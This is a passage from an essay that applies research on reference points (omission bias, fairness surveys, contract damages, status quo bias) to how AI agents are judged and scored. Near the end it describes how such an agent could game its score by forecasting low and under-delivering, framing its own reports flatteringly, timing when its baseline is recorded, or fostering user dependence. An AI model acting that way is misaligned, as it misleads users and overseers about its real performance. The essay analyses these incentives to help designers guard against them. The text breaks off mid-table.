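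The starting state still had a large effect on the ratings. In the pension experiment, people judged the decision to stay with a fund or switch to another. The table shows the average ratings when the chosen fund would pay 8 percent and the other would have paid 9.

| Decision | Current fund pays 7% | Current fund pays 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, and get 8% | +7 | −36 |
| Switch, and get 8% | −7 | −52 |

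A higher starting rate lowered the ratings by 43 to 45 points, and switching lowered them by another 14 to 16. People seem to have made two comparisons at once. The old rate affected how good 8 percent looked, and whether the choice meant acting or not acting affected how they judged it.

Other parts of the data fit Baron and Ritov's explanation less well. If people count doing nothing as zero, they should rate an act positively when its outcome is better and negatively when its outcome is worse. The average rating of the two options should therefore be higher when doing nothing is the worse option, and in several experiments it was. People should also rate doing nothing at exactly zero more often than they rate acting at zero. Spranca and colleagues had found this in a medical experiment, but Baron and Ritov did not. In the pension and unemployment experiment, people mostly gave zeros to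 options that kept the old rate, which suggests that they treated the starting state as neutral.

Loss aversion also implies that people should rate omissions higher than acts even when the outcome is the better of the two. In the unemployment scenario, people tended to rate acts higher in that case. This fits Kahneman and Dale Miller's older idea that acts produce stronger reactions than omissions, whether the outcome is good or bad, because it is easier to imagine not having acted than having acted.

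Baron and Ritov suggest that a simple rule would explain most of their results: avoid acts that cause harm compared with doing nothing, even if the benefits make up for the harm. This is close to an impact penalty that uses the inaction baseline and counts only decreases. The rule doesn't explain why people sometimes preferred doing nothing regardless of the outcome, and Baron and Ritov say they don't know why.

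### How large is the effect?

In the tennis experiment, students read the different endings side by side, which might have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans who each saw only one ending of each story. People still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, by a little under half a standard deviation, and the difference for responsibility was about the same size.

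*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between how people treated harm by acting and harm by failing to act, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. The results showed some signs of publication bias, but the difference remained after most corrections for it.

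This effect is moderate, and many people don't show it. Spranca and colleagues wrote that most subjects in most of their experiments made no distinction between acts and omissions. A later paper, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, reported that some people have the opposite bias, towards action. An agent that applied the inaction baseline strictly would therefore be more lenient towards failing to act than many of the people it works for.

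### Causing harm and merely being there

People who show omission bias often explain it by causation. In the tennis experiment, 22 of the 26 students who showed the bias and gave clear answers said that John played a greater part in causing the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing, and that this was why they judged him more harshly. Jamison and colleagues also found that people who saw a stronger causal link rated the behaviour more immoral. But people may say that John caused less because they have already decided to blame him less, so these findings don't rule out a role for a reference point.

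Another story from Spranca and colleagues shows that causation and reference points are hard to separate. A soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission makes sure that a radio message ordering him to go never arrives. In the endings below, "worse" means that the message would otherwise have arrived.

| What the soldier does | Worse than if he had done nothing? | Worse than if he had not been there? |
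|---|---|---|
| Leaves a badly aimed antenna as it is | no | no |
| Stays where his body blocks the signal | no | yes |
| Steps away from a badly aimed antenna that works only with him beside it | yes | no |
| Turns the antenna the wrong way | yes | yes |

Of 27 people, 14 thought it worse for a soldier to block the signal than to leave the antenna alone, although the soldier does nothing in either case. Fourteen also thought it worse to turn the antenna than to step away from it, although both are acts. The two cases in each pair differ in whether the message would have arrived without the soldier. Acting also mattered separately. When an act and an omission matched in this respect, 18 people in one pair and 10 in the other judged the act worse.

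AI safety researchers have used both of these versions of inaction: an agent that is present but idle, and an agent that was never switched on. An agent that keeps a shared file locked while it waits for instructions is like the soldier blocking the signal. Judged against a no-op baseline, it does nothing wrong, but colleagues who can't edit the file will think it does.

When people say that somebody caused less harm, they partly mean that the harm would have happened without that person, which is a comparison with a reference point. But their idea of causation also includes how directly the person caused the harm, which no reference point can express. In another story, an angry man's neighbour has parked a car on a hill, and it rolls down. In one ending, the man pushes the car. In the other, its brakes are faulty and he removes a rock from its path. The neighbour would have been better off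 in both cases if the man had done nothing, yet 9 of the 27 people thought that pushing the car was worse, and nobody thought the opposite. When Spranca and colleagues asked another 20 people, only 4 made this distinction, so this evidence is weak. But *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* also concludes that the bias depends largely on whether somebody causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on action and inaction as such.

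People may also prefer harmful omissions because of how others judge harmful acts, as *The omission strategy* argues. One participant in Spranca and colleagues' medical experiment preferred a 20 percent risk of brain damage from doing nothing to a 15 percent risk from treatment, explaining that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred." If avoiding blame is a common motive, a person's choice to do nothing is poor evidence that they think doing nothing is harmless.

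### When somebody has a duty to act

A duty to act seems to reduce omission bias in general. John has no special duty to protect Lendl's health, but some people who judged the silent witness as harshly as the lying one said that she had a duty to report the truth. The 2022 meta-analysis found some indication that a person's role affects the size of the asymmetry. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman on an earlier version of the analysis, reported that the asymmetry may be weaker when the actor has a lot of responsibility for the victim.

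An online experiment with 2,400 people supports the same conclusion. According to Scientific American, participants imagined a flu with a 10 percent risk of death and a vaccine with a 5 percent risk. People in the role of a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than people deciding for themselves. But in Spranca and colleagues' medical experiment with 48 people, the same participants rated inaction an average of 11 points higher than action when they imagined being a doctor, and 23 points higher when they imagined being a public health official. The difference between roles was not significant, but it gives no sign that the official's responsibility reduced the bias.

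None of this shows that duty fully reverses the asymmetry. It is terrible for a lifeguard to watch a swimmer drown, but worse to hold the swimmer under. Duty more plausibly changes which choice people will forgive. A passer-by who can't swim well may be right to stay on the beach, but a lifeguard who breaks a swimmer's arm during a rescue is easier to excuse than one who doesn't attempt a rescue. Spranca and colleagues suggest that a preference for action might predominate when people expect somebody to act.

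An agent that a user hires to keep watch is in the lifeguard's position. Suppose it monitors a server overnight, notices that the disk is filling up and does nothing, and the website goes down. It did no harm compared with an agent that stayed idle, but it may have done a great deal compared with having no such agent, because the user might then have set an alarm or asked a colleague to check. The experiments used human actors, so they can't show whether people would forgive an AI's failure to act as readily as a person's. But according to Spranca and colleagues, one common reason for forgiving an omission is that the person may not have known what was happening. That reason doesn't apply to the monitoring agent if its log shows that it noticed the problem.

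## Expectations, promises and entitlements as reference points

The user whose monitoring agent gave no warning of the full disk will feel let down even if the website would have gone down without the agent too. People often call it a loss when they don't get what they were due, even if they end up no worse off than before. Kőszegi and Rabin's model instead sets the reference point by what people predict they will get. A user may predict that an agent will make mistakes and still feel entitled to correct work.

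### Prices and wages that people call unfair

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) studied such claims by telephoning randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asking them to rate the conduct of imaginary firms. In one story, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82 percent called the increase unfair.

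Most people compared the store's new price with the old one and concluded that the store was taking advantage. The inaction baseline instead compares the sale with the store staying shut. By that comparison the sale leaves customers better off, since someone who chooses to pay 20 dollars for a shovel presumably prefers the shovel to the money, although they gain less than they would have the day before.

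Other stories came in pairs, with different people hearing each version.

| What the employer does | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Cuts a current employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour because others now work for less | 83% |
| Pays $7 to a replacement after the employee leaves | 27% |
| Cuts wages by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% |
| Raises wages by 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |
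| Cuts wages by 10% | 61% |
| Drops a yearly bonus of 10% | 20% |

In the middle pair, workers lose about the same purchasing power either way. Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference by the reference point. People compare the new wage with the old one in dollars, so a cut looks like a loss and a small raise looks like a gain, whatever has happened to prices. People can also see a bonus as something extra, so taking it away only cancels a gain.

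### The reference transaction

Kahneman and colleagues call the standard behind these answers the reference transaction, a relevant precedent with a price or wage and a normal profit for the firm. If the two parties have dealt before, their most recent terms usually become the precedent, unless they agreed those terms were temporary. Otherwise people look to the going rate. The photocopying shop's employee in the first pair therefore has a claim to 9 dollars, but a replacement, who has no history with the shop, does not.

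The claim applies only within a particular arrangement. In another story, a house painter moves into landscaping, where wages are lower, and cuts the pay of two assistants from 9 dollars an hour to 7. Only 37 percent of respondents called this unfair, although the assistants lost as much as the employee in the photocopying shop.

Most respondents also thought a firm was entitled to protect its usual profit, even at other people's expense. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and raised the price by 30 cents, 79 percent found it acceptable. Three quarters accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs, even though the tenant had a fixed income and would have to move out. A 5 percent wage cut seemed unfair to 77 percent of respondents if the company was making money, but to only 32 percent if it was losing money.

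The workers lose the same 5 percent in both versions, so no baseline for the workers alone can explain these answers. People were also comparing the firm's profit with its usual level. Kahneman and colleagues call this dual entitlement, and it leaves the firm some freedom to keep extra profit when things go well. When a factory's costs fell by 20 dollars a table, 53 percent of respondents thought it acceptable for the factory to keep its price the same.

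The reference transaction is the one people regard as normal, whether or not it is just. Kahneman and colleagues think that terms people resent at first can become the accepted standard if they last long enough. An entitlement is therefore less fixed than it feels to the person who has it.

### Contracts as reference points

A written agreement can specify more exactly what each side is due. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) propose that people judge the outcome of a deal against the outcomes their contract allows. In one of their examples, a court can establish whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was good. A caterer who feels cheated can therefore meet the contract's literal terms but skimp on the cake, which Hart and Moore call shading.

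They assume that each party feels entitled to the best result the contract permits. If $u$ is what a party receives and $u_{\max}$ is the most the contract would have allowed, the party's sense of grievance is

$$a = u_{\max} - u.$$

A party with a grievance of size $a$ shades, or cuts corners, until the other side has lost $\theta a$, where $\theta$ is above 0 and at most 1. Suppose the contract lets the customer pay anything from 1,000 to 1,200 euros, and the customer pays 1,000. The caterer's grievance is 200 euros. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the caterer cuts enough corners to cost the customer 100 euros. With a fixed price of 1,000 euros, the caterer would have received the same money and had no grievance. But the parties can't adjust a fixed price if costs change.

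Hart and Moore acknowledged that no existing experiment supported exactly these assumptions. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) supplied one, with 328 students in Zurich as buyers and sellers. Each buyer offered either a fixed-price contract or a flexible one, which let the buyer choose the price later from a range. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The seller then delivered normal quality, worth 140 points to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

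The seller's production costs turned out to be low in four out of five cases on average. The results below are for those cases.

| | Fixed price | Flexible price |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Sellers delivering normal quality | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 78.9 |

Sellers with flexible contracts received more money than sellers with fixed-price contracts, but sabotaged their work more often. Only the flexible contract allowed any trade when costs were high, yet buyers earned more overall with a fixed price (77.9 points versus 68.9).

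Sellers seem to have been reacting to disappointed hopes of a higher price, not just to buyers' lack of generosity. Fehr and colleagues point out that offering a fixed price is also ungenerous, since sellers earn less that way, but sellers rarely punished that choice. They also ran a version in which the top of the flexible range was 95 instead of 140. This left only one possible price when costs were high, so sellers could not hope for more. The average price in those cases fell from 98.4 to 95, yet sellers seemed more content, and the share delivering normal quality rose from 70 to 95 percent.

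How the terms were set also mattered. When a computer drew the fixed prices at random from the earlier auction results, so sellers no longer competed, the share of sellers delivering normal quality fell from 94 to 84 percent. People seem more willing to accept a low price if a market set it. A user who clicks through a company's standard terms hasn't taken part in anything like an auction, and may feel entitled to more than those terms allow.

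Most instructions to an agent are less formal than these contracts, and users often change them partway through. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* that the basic effect persists when the parties can make informal agreements and renegotiate. This is some reason to expect the effect outside formal contracts, though the people in these experiments were dealing with other people, not with AI agents.

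### How courts choose the comparison

Courts need a definite reference point because they have to award a sum of money. In tort law, which deals with wrongs such as negligence and trespass, the aim is to put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong. Lord Blackburn gave the classic statement of this rule in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880), a case about coal taken from under someone's land without permission. The plot was too small for the owner to have mined it himself, so he might never have earned anything from the coal. He still received damages for it because it belonged to him, as well as damages for harm to the houses above it.

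According to i-law's *Damages in tort*, the same rule covers claims in contract. The wrong in contract is breaking a promise, so the court compares the person's position with the one they would have been in if the promise had been kept, a position they never had.

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, thought this a strange kind of compensation. A person who doesn't receive a promised profit has lost something, they wrote, "only by reference to an unstated ought". They distinguished three interests that a court might protect:

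- **Expectation:** the court puts the person where they would have been if the other side had kept the promise.
- **Reliance:** the court puts them where they were before the promise, undoing the harm they suffered by acting on it.
- **Restitution:** the court makes the other side give back what it received.

Fuller and Perdue thought restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help and expectation the weakest. They recognised that people feel a broken promise has deprived them of something that was theirs, even if they hadn't yet acted on the promise. But they doubted that this feeling could explain the law, since courts decline to enforce many promises whose breach people resent.

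When someone breaks a contract, courts protect the other party's expectation interest, which depends on what performance would actually have been worth, even if that party hoped for more. Open Casebook's *Remedies* reprints an example from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A landowner pays for a test well on neighbouring land, and both sides believe it will add a million dollars to the value of the landowner's property. The driller refuses to drill, and the region then turns out to have no oil. The landowner's expectation interest is zero, because a completed well would have been worthless.

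In the other, a builder lays the foundation for a 10,000-dollar monument in a customer's yard and then abandons the job. Another contractor would charge 6,000 dollars to finish it. The monument is so ugly that it would lower the price of the house, but the customer is still due the 6,000 dollars, because the work is valued by its worth to the person who ordered it. By this standard, an agent could not justify leaving a job undone on the grounds that it thought the result would be ugly.

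How far short the portfolio user fell, having heard the figure of 950 euros and ended with 900, depends on what the company promised. If it guaranteed 950, the user is 50 euros short. If it promised only to trade with care, and the last trade was careless, the user is 30 euros short, because careful trading would have left 930. If 950 was just a forecast, missing it breaks no promise, though the user may be just as disappointed.

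### Three awards for one failed job

Suppose a shop owner pays a company 200 euros in advance for its agent to move the shop to a new website, and spends another 100 euros on photographs that fit only the new site. The new site would have earned the owner 500 euros before subtracting these costs. The agent stops halfway, leaving nothing usable, and carelessly deletes customer records that cost 150 euros to restore. The owner is now 450 euros worse off than at the start.

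| What the court compares with | Owner's position in that case | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deleted the records (tort) | −300 | 150 |
| The owner never made the contract (reliance) | 0 | 450 |
| The company kept its promise (expectation) | +200 | 650 |

These figures assume that the company is legally responsible for what its agent did and that the deletion counts as a tort in its own right. The awards overlap, so the owner can't collect all three. A court that protected only the restitution interest would order the company to return the fee of 200.

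The owner would recover less than 650 if they could have limited the damage. According to Open Casebook, people cannot recover losses they could have avoided by finding a substitute, or losses that were unforeseeable or too uncertain. If another company would have finished the site in time for 250, the award drops to 400, which covers 250 for the substitute and 150 for the lost records.

The reliance figure can be higher than 450. The owner may have turned down a rival who would have built the site for a fee of 300, leaving the owner with a net gain of 100 after the cost of the photographs. If the court counted that lost opportunity, the award would be 550. Fuller and Perdue thought the reliance interest could include such missed gains, but left open whether courts should award damages for them.

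That comparison is close to the version of the inaction baseline in which nobody ever switched the agent on. It differs from a baseline of no-ops, in which the agent is on but does nothing, because the owner has still turned the rival away by hiring the agent.

### What an instruction entitles a user to

Once an agent accepts a task, its user has reason to plan around the result, so the instruction becomes a standard for judging the work, even though nobody can sue the agent for breaking its word. Suppose a user asks an agent to translate 20 letters by Friday and it translates 12. The user has 12 more translated letters than if the agent had done nothing, but 8 fewer than they asked for. If a human translator would otherwise have done all 20, giving the job to the agent also left the user worse off than not giving it the job. A report that mentioned only the 12 finished letters would be true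 but would omit the 8 unfinished ones, which the user most needed to know about.

Other jobs leave the user with little or nothing if the agent stops halfway. In another of the Restatement's examples, a builder has spent $60,000 on a building when the owner calls off the work, and the unfinished structure may be worth only $40,000 to the owner. A half-moved website may be worse than no move at all if the old site no longer works. An agent that might not finish should therefore try to order the work so that each stage leaves something usable, and warn the user before it passes a point where stopping would leave them worse off.

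An agent can also follow an instruction exactly and still give the user less than they are owed. Kahneman and colleagues described a customer who leaves a car at a garage and asks for an expensive part to be replaced. The mechanic finds that a cheap repair would do, but can't reach the customer. Replacing the part obeys the instruction and earns the mechanic much more money. Respondents expected only about four mechanics in ten to save the customer the money. That was a prediction and didn't imply approval. A customer who predicted the same thing would probably still feel cheated on learning the truth. So expecting agents to behave badly doesn't reduce what they owe their users.

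That doesn't permit an agent to ignore instructions whenever it has a better idea. The mechanic can be fairly sure that a customer who asked for a new part wanted a working car, but the customer who ordered the ugly monument wanted the monument itself. When an agent can reach the user, asking is safer than guessing which kind of instruction it has received.

Vague instructions resemble Fehr and colleagues' flexible contracts. A user who asks for "a cheap hotel" and gets a room for 120 euros may be annoyed to see another for 80. If the agent had first proposed a limit of 120 and the user had agreed, the same booking might have seemed fine. The parallel is loose, because the disappointed people in the experiment were the ones doing the work, but it suggests that users and agents should settle the points they are most likely to disagree about, such as cost and deadline, before the work begins.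 Hart and Moore similarly recommend that contracts restrict the price more tightly than the details of the product.

### Learning what people are owed

An agent can read some entitlements directly from an instruction or a contract. For the rest, it needs to know what people in that setting regard as normal. It can start from the rules that Kahneman and colleagues found by looking for the latest terms between the same parties, checking whether anyone called them temporary, and using the going rate if the parties have no history. For example, an agent that renews a user's subscriptions could treat last year's price as the reference unless that price was an introductory offer.

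Past dealings are useful evidence because they help form people's sense of fairness. Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, found in experiments that buyers used to high prices were more likely to consider high prices fair, and that employees used to high wages were more likely to consider low wages unfair. An agent with access to a person's earlier transactions could therefore make a reasonable guess at what that person would object to.

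What people have accepted in the past can be a poor guide to what they consider fair, because people put up with many things they resent. A record of the prices they paid, for example, doesn't show which ones they thought were fair. An agent's own conduct can also become the precedent. If it delivers every report two days late and the user stops complaining, an agent that learns from this history will count those reports as on time.

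Asking people avoids part of this problem, and the telephone surveys are a good model. Kahneman and colleagues changed one fact at a time, such as whether the company was losing money, and showed each version to different people. A designer could test an agent's conduct the same way. One group would judge an agent that left a task unfinished, and another would judge one that did so after warning the user. Comparing their judgments would show whether the warning changes what people think the agent owed.

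### When norms conflict

People who share the same principles can still disagree when more than one precedent fits. When a shortage led a car dealer to charge 200 dollars above list price, 71 percent of respondents called it unfair. When a dealer who had been selling at 200 dollars below list price went back to list price, 42 percent called it unfair. Customers pay 200 dollars more in both cases, but in the second, some people seem to have used the discounted price as the reference and others the list price. Kahneman and colleagues expect fairness disputes to be most likely in such cases, and more data about what people consider fair won't settle them. An agent negotiating for the buyer can argue from the discounted price, but it should expect the dealer to find the list price just as natural a reference.

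A user's instruction can also conflict with what other people think they are due. Suppose the owner of the hardware store tells a pricing agent to charge 20 dollars for shovels after the storm. The instruction gives the owner a claim on the agent's work, but customers will still think 15 dollars is the proper price. If the increase is legal, the agent could reasonably make it after telling the owner how customers are likely to react. The owner has reason to listen, since 68 percent of respondents in one of the surveys said they would go to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed.

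Norms also vary between places. For example, waiters can count on tips in some countries but not in others. The surveys covered two Canadian cities in 1984 and 1985, and Kahneman and colleagues thought their general conclusion probably held elsewhere but the detailed rules might differ. The rules may also have changed since then, because people who often buy airline tickets are used to prices that rise with demand.

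Legal rules differ as well. Fuller and Perdue noted that the German Civil Code limits some claims to the reliance interest, which there includes missed gains. Under such a rule, the shop owner could claim 450 euros, or 550 with the rival's offer, but not the 650 for the promised site. An agent that makes agreements across borders needs to know which law governs each one, since the same broken promise can cost its user different amounts. Where custom differs and no law settles the question, the agent can ask both sides at the start which practice they mean to follow, because once one of them feels cheated, each will probably think their own practice was the obvious one.

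## Whether an agent should adopt or correct a person's reference point

A user who expected 950 euros and ended with 900 may call the result a loss. The agent that managed the money could accept that description or point out that the portfolio would have fallen to 800 if left untouched. Even if the agent knows the user's reference point, it still has to decide which response to give and which comparison should guide its next decision.

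### Losing something familiar

In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected to losing the old drink rather than to the taste of the new one, and the company later brought the old one back. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that this kind of preference can be fully rational.

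Some theories hold that people's reasons ultimately come from what they want. On these theories, a critic can object to a preference for the status quo if it is uninformed, but people often have that preference even when they know just as much about the alternatives. The critic could also insist on counting only the preferences people would have if they didn't know which option was the status quo. Nebel points out that this rules out the bias by definition without showing what is wrong with it.

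An agent that replaces a user's familiar calendar with a better one is in the same position as Coca-Cola when it introduced New Coke. The user may miss the old calendar even if they would have picked the new one when starting from scratch, and an agent that dismisses this is putting its own view of the user's life ahead of theirs. Bostrom and Ord (2006) mostly criticize status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*, but they accept that attachment to what one already has need not be irrational. In one experiment on the endowment effect, about 90 percent of students who had just received a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other, and Bostrom and Ord grant that the students may simply have become fond of their gifts.

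### The same outcome in different words

Attachment can't explain every case. Bostrom and Ord also describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent of participants chose the certain option when the description gave the number saved, but only 22 percent did when it gave the number who would die. An agent that adopted whichever reference point the wording suggested would recommend different programmes depending on who wrote the briefing.

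Habit can have a similar effect. In a survey, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and 5.8 percent preferred the reliable one. Some of these customers may have had good reasons, such as owning a generator, but it would be surprising if both groups had happened to start with the service that suited them best.

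People also adapt to gains and losses. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* (Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong, 2012) repeats Kahneman's example of Jack and Jill, who each have 5 million today. Yesterday Jack had 1 million and Jill had 9 million, so Jack is happier. But if both asked an agent how to live on 5 million for the next thirty years, yesterday's wealth should hardly affect the answer. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last, so Jill may be a poor judge of how she will feel in a year.

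### What people pay and what they accept

Economists measure the value of a change in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give to get something, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take to give it up. Standard theory predicts that the two will usually be close. In one experiment that Knetsch and colleagues describe, people would pay an average of $5.60 for a 50% chance of winning $20, but wanted $10.87 to give up the same chance.

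Horowitz and McConnell reviewed about 200 such comparisons in 2002. The median ratio of WTA to WTP was over 2.5, and a few very large ratios pulled the mean up to 6.7. Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found an average ratio of 3.28 overall and 6.23 for environmental goods. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, for people with experience of valuing the item, and in studies that gave people a reason to answer truthfully. Hypothetical questions and weak methods did not fully explain it. Some of the gap is unrelated to reference points, since people can't pay more than they have but can ask for any amount.

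The gap can be especially wide for risks. In a study of pesticides, consumers wanted nearly nine times as much to accept a small increase in the risk of injury as they would pay for an equal decrease. Three quarters of them would not accept a higher risk at any discount. An agent that saves its user money by taking slightly more risk with their data may therefore be making a trade most users would refuse.

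Knetsch and colleagues argue that the right way to measure a change's value depends on the reference state. Drivers stuck behind an overturned truck probably think of an open road as normal, so clearing the road ends a loss. The value of clearing it is then the amount the drivers would accept to leave it blocked, though analysts almost always ask what people would pay.

Suppose a fault in an agent's software destroys a user's photographs, and a specialist can recover them for 60 euros.

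| Measure | Value to the user | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most the user would pay to get them back | 40 | 60 | leave them |
| The least the user would accept to go without them | 100 | 60 | recover them |

The second measure is correct by Knetsch and colleagues' reasoning, because having the photographs was the normal state. Who pays also matters. If the company is responsible, recovering the photographs for 60 euros is cheaper than compensating the user with 100. But a user who had to pay the specialist would rather keep the 60 euros. Hammitt notes in *Implications of the WTP-WTA Disparity for Benefit-Cost Analysis* that when the same person gets the benefits and bears the costs, their preference can't depend on which question they ask themselves. So the agent should arrange the recovery at the company's expense rather than bill the user.

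### A preference or a mistake

Economists distinguish decision utility, which explains what a person chooses, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the result feels. The two differ if people overestimate how much a loss will hurt, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) cites both a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which found that people wrongly predict that losses will be painful, and later research suggesting that the pain is real.

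Reck and Seibold handle the uncertainty by calculating welfare both ways:

$$\text{welfare} = u(x) + y + \pi\, v(x, r).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the ordinary benefit of an amount $x$ of some good, $y$ is the money left for everything else, and $v(x,r)$ is the feeling of gain or loss compared with the reference point $r$. People choose as if $\pi$ were 1. An evaluator sets $\pi$ to 1 if the feeling is part of the person's welfare and to 0 if it is a bias.

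Suppose a user's first taxi ride each month is worth 19 euros to them, the second 17, and each later ride 2 euros less than the one before. A ride costs 12 euros, so four rides would be best. But the user also feels a loss of 4 euros for every ride short of the number they regard as normal.

| Rides the user regards as normal | Rides taken | Net benefit if the feeling is a bias | Net benefit if the feeling counts |
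|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

If the feeling is a bias, a high reference point makes the user waste money on rides they barely want. If the feeling counts toward the user's welfare, they also suffer from the rides they go without. Either way, they would be better off with a lower reference point. Reck and Seibold prove that this holds generally when people are loss averse about a single good and the feeling is proportional to the loss.

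Reck and Seibold simulated two reforms for German workers, who tend to retire at exactly the official "normal" age. One reform raised that age from 65 to 66, and the other paid a larger bonus for working past it. Each delayed retirement by an average of 4.5 months. The figures below are in euros per worker and include the effect on the pension system's finances.

| Reform | If felt losses are a bias | If felt losses count |
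|---|---|---|
| Normal retirement age rises to 66 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Larger bonus for working longer | +8,219 | −523 |

The bonus gets people to work past the age they still regard as normal for retiring, so they feel they are missing out on leisure. Whether the bonus is worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on whether that feeling counts. An agent that rewards its user for going to the gym has the same problem. It can't tell whether the rewards make the user better off without deciding how much the user's sense of sacrifice matters.

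The retirement-age result supports lowering people's expectations only within limits. Reck and Seibold doubt that workers would accept 80 as a normal age to retire, and the published version, *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2026), reports gains only for local increases in the age. Raising the age also usually comes with a cut in pension benefits for people who retire earlier. With that cut, workers were worse off on average by 2,379 euros if felt losses are treated as a bias and by 1,268 euros if they count toward welfare, while the pension system gained about 10,000 euros. An agent working for the pension system and one working for a worker could therefore use the same model and give opposite advice.

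### Testing an agent's reluctance to change things

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks whether someone prefers the status quo for a good reason. If a person thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the next question is whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels are, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

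An agent that receives a penalty for any change from the present state will often fail this test. Suppose it keeps deleted files for 30 days, each extra day is worth 1 euro to the user, and the penalty is 2 for every day added or removed. The agent won't move to 31 days, because it would gain 1 and lose 2, and it won't move to 29 either. It would also keep a setting of 10 or 60 days if it started there, solely because of the penalty.

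The usual reply is that change is costly. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be better off with the metric system but would have to spend a huge amount to switch. They accept that this can justify leaving things alone, but point out that the cost comes once and the benefit is permanent. If keeping files for longer takes 100 euros of work to set up and saves the user 5 euros a month, the change pays for itself in 20 months. A penalty meant to represent transition costs should therefore reflect the actual work involved.

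Nebel adds that uncertainty and the effort of deliberating are legitimate reasons to leave things alone. An agent that doesn't know why somebody chose 30 days has good reason to leave the number alone, since the law may require it, but it also has reason to ask. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of passing it.

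To take transition costs into account, Bostrom and Ord propose a second version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent gene therapy would exactly make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even if there had never been any poison. The status quo can mean either the current level or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and in this story the two differ.

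The same reasoning can go wrong in an office. Suppose a sales report arrives at 10 every morning, and a problem at a supplier is about to delay it until 11. An agent spends 500 euros to make the software an hour faster, so the report still arrives at 10. When the supplier recovers, the report starts arriving at 9, and nobody wants the agent to add a delay. But that doesn't show it would have been worth spending 500 euros just to get the report at 9. If the team meets at 10:30, a report at 11 is useless and one at 9 is little better than one at 10. The test therefore doesn't fully answer the argument from transition costs when a step down would do much more harm than a step up would do good.

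### How an agent can move the reference point

Scoring an agent against a reference point gives it a reason to influence that reference point. Suppose one agent forecasts 950 euros and delivers 930, while another forecasts 850, trades carelessly and delivers 900. Measured against expectations, the first is 20 short and the second is 50 ahead, although the second agent's user has 30 euros less. Rewarding accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough, because an agent could forecast 850 and then deliberately deliver no more than that.

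Reck and Seibold show that, under simple loss aversion, lowering expectations can make the user better off by either measure of welfare, so a satisfaction survey might not reveal the problem. Competition helps, since a user who sees other agents delivering 930 will stop expecting 850. But lowering expectations isn't always manipulation, because an agent that expects the market to fall should say so. A designer could score the agent against a forecast from a source it can't influence, which would remove the incentive to manipulate expectations without discouraging honest warnings.

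Wording can also set a person's reference point. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied for shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. An agent that writes its own reports could likewise choose the comparison that makes its work look best.

If the score compares the result with the starting state, the agent can improve its score by choosing when to record that state. In the falling market, an agent that claimed to be preparing for the first few weeks and recorded its start when the portfolio had fallen to 940 euros would report a loss of 40 euros instead of 100. The starting state should be recorded when the user hands over the task.

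Comparing an agent's actions with inaction rewards it for making people depend on it, at least if the comparison is reset periodically. Suppose an agent collects a freelancer's unpaid invoices, and the company scores it each year against what the freelancer would collect if the agent did nothing that year. By the third year, the freelancer has cancelled their accounting software and lost track of who owes what, so they would collect less without the agent, and the agent's score rises.

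| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Collected with the agent | 9,500 | 9,300 |
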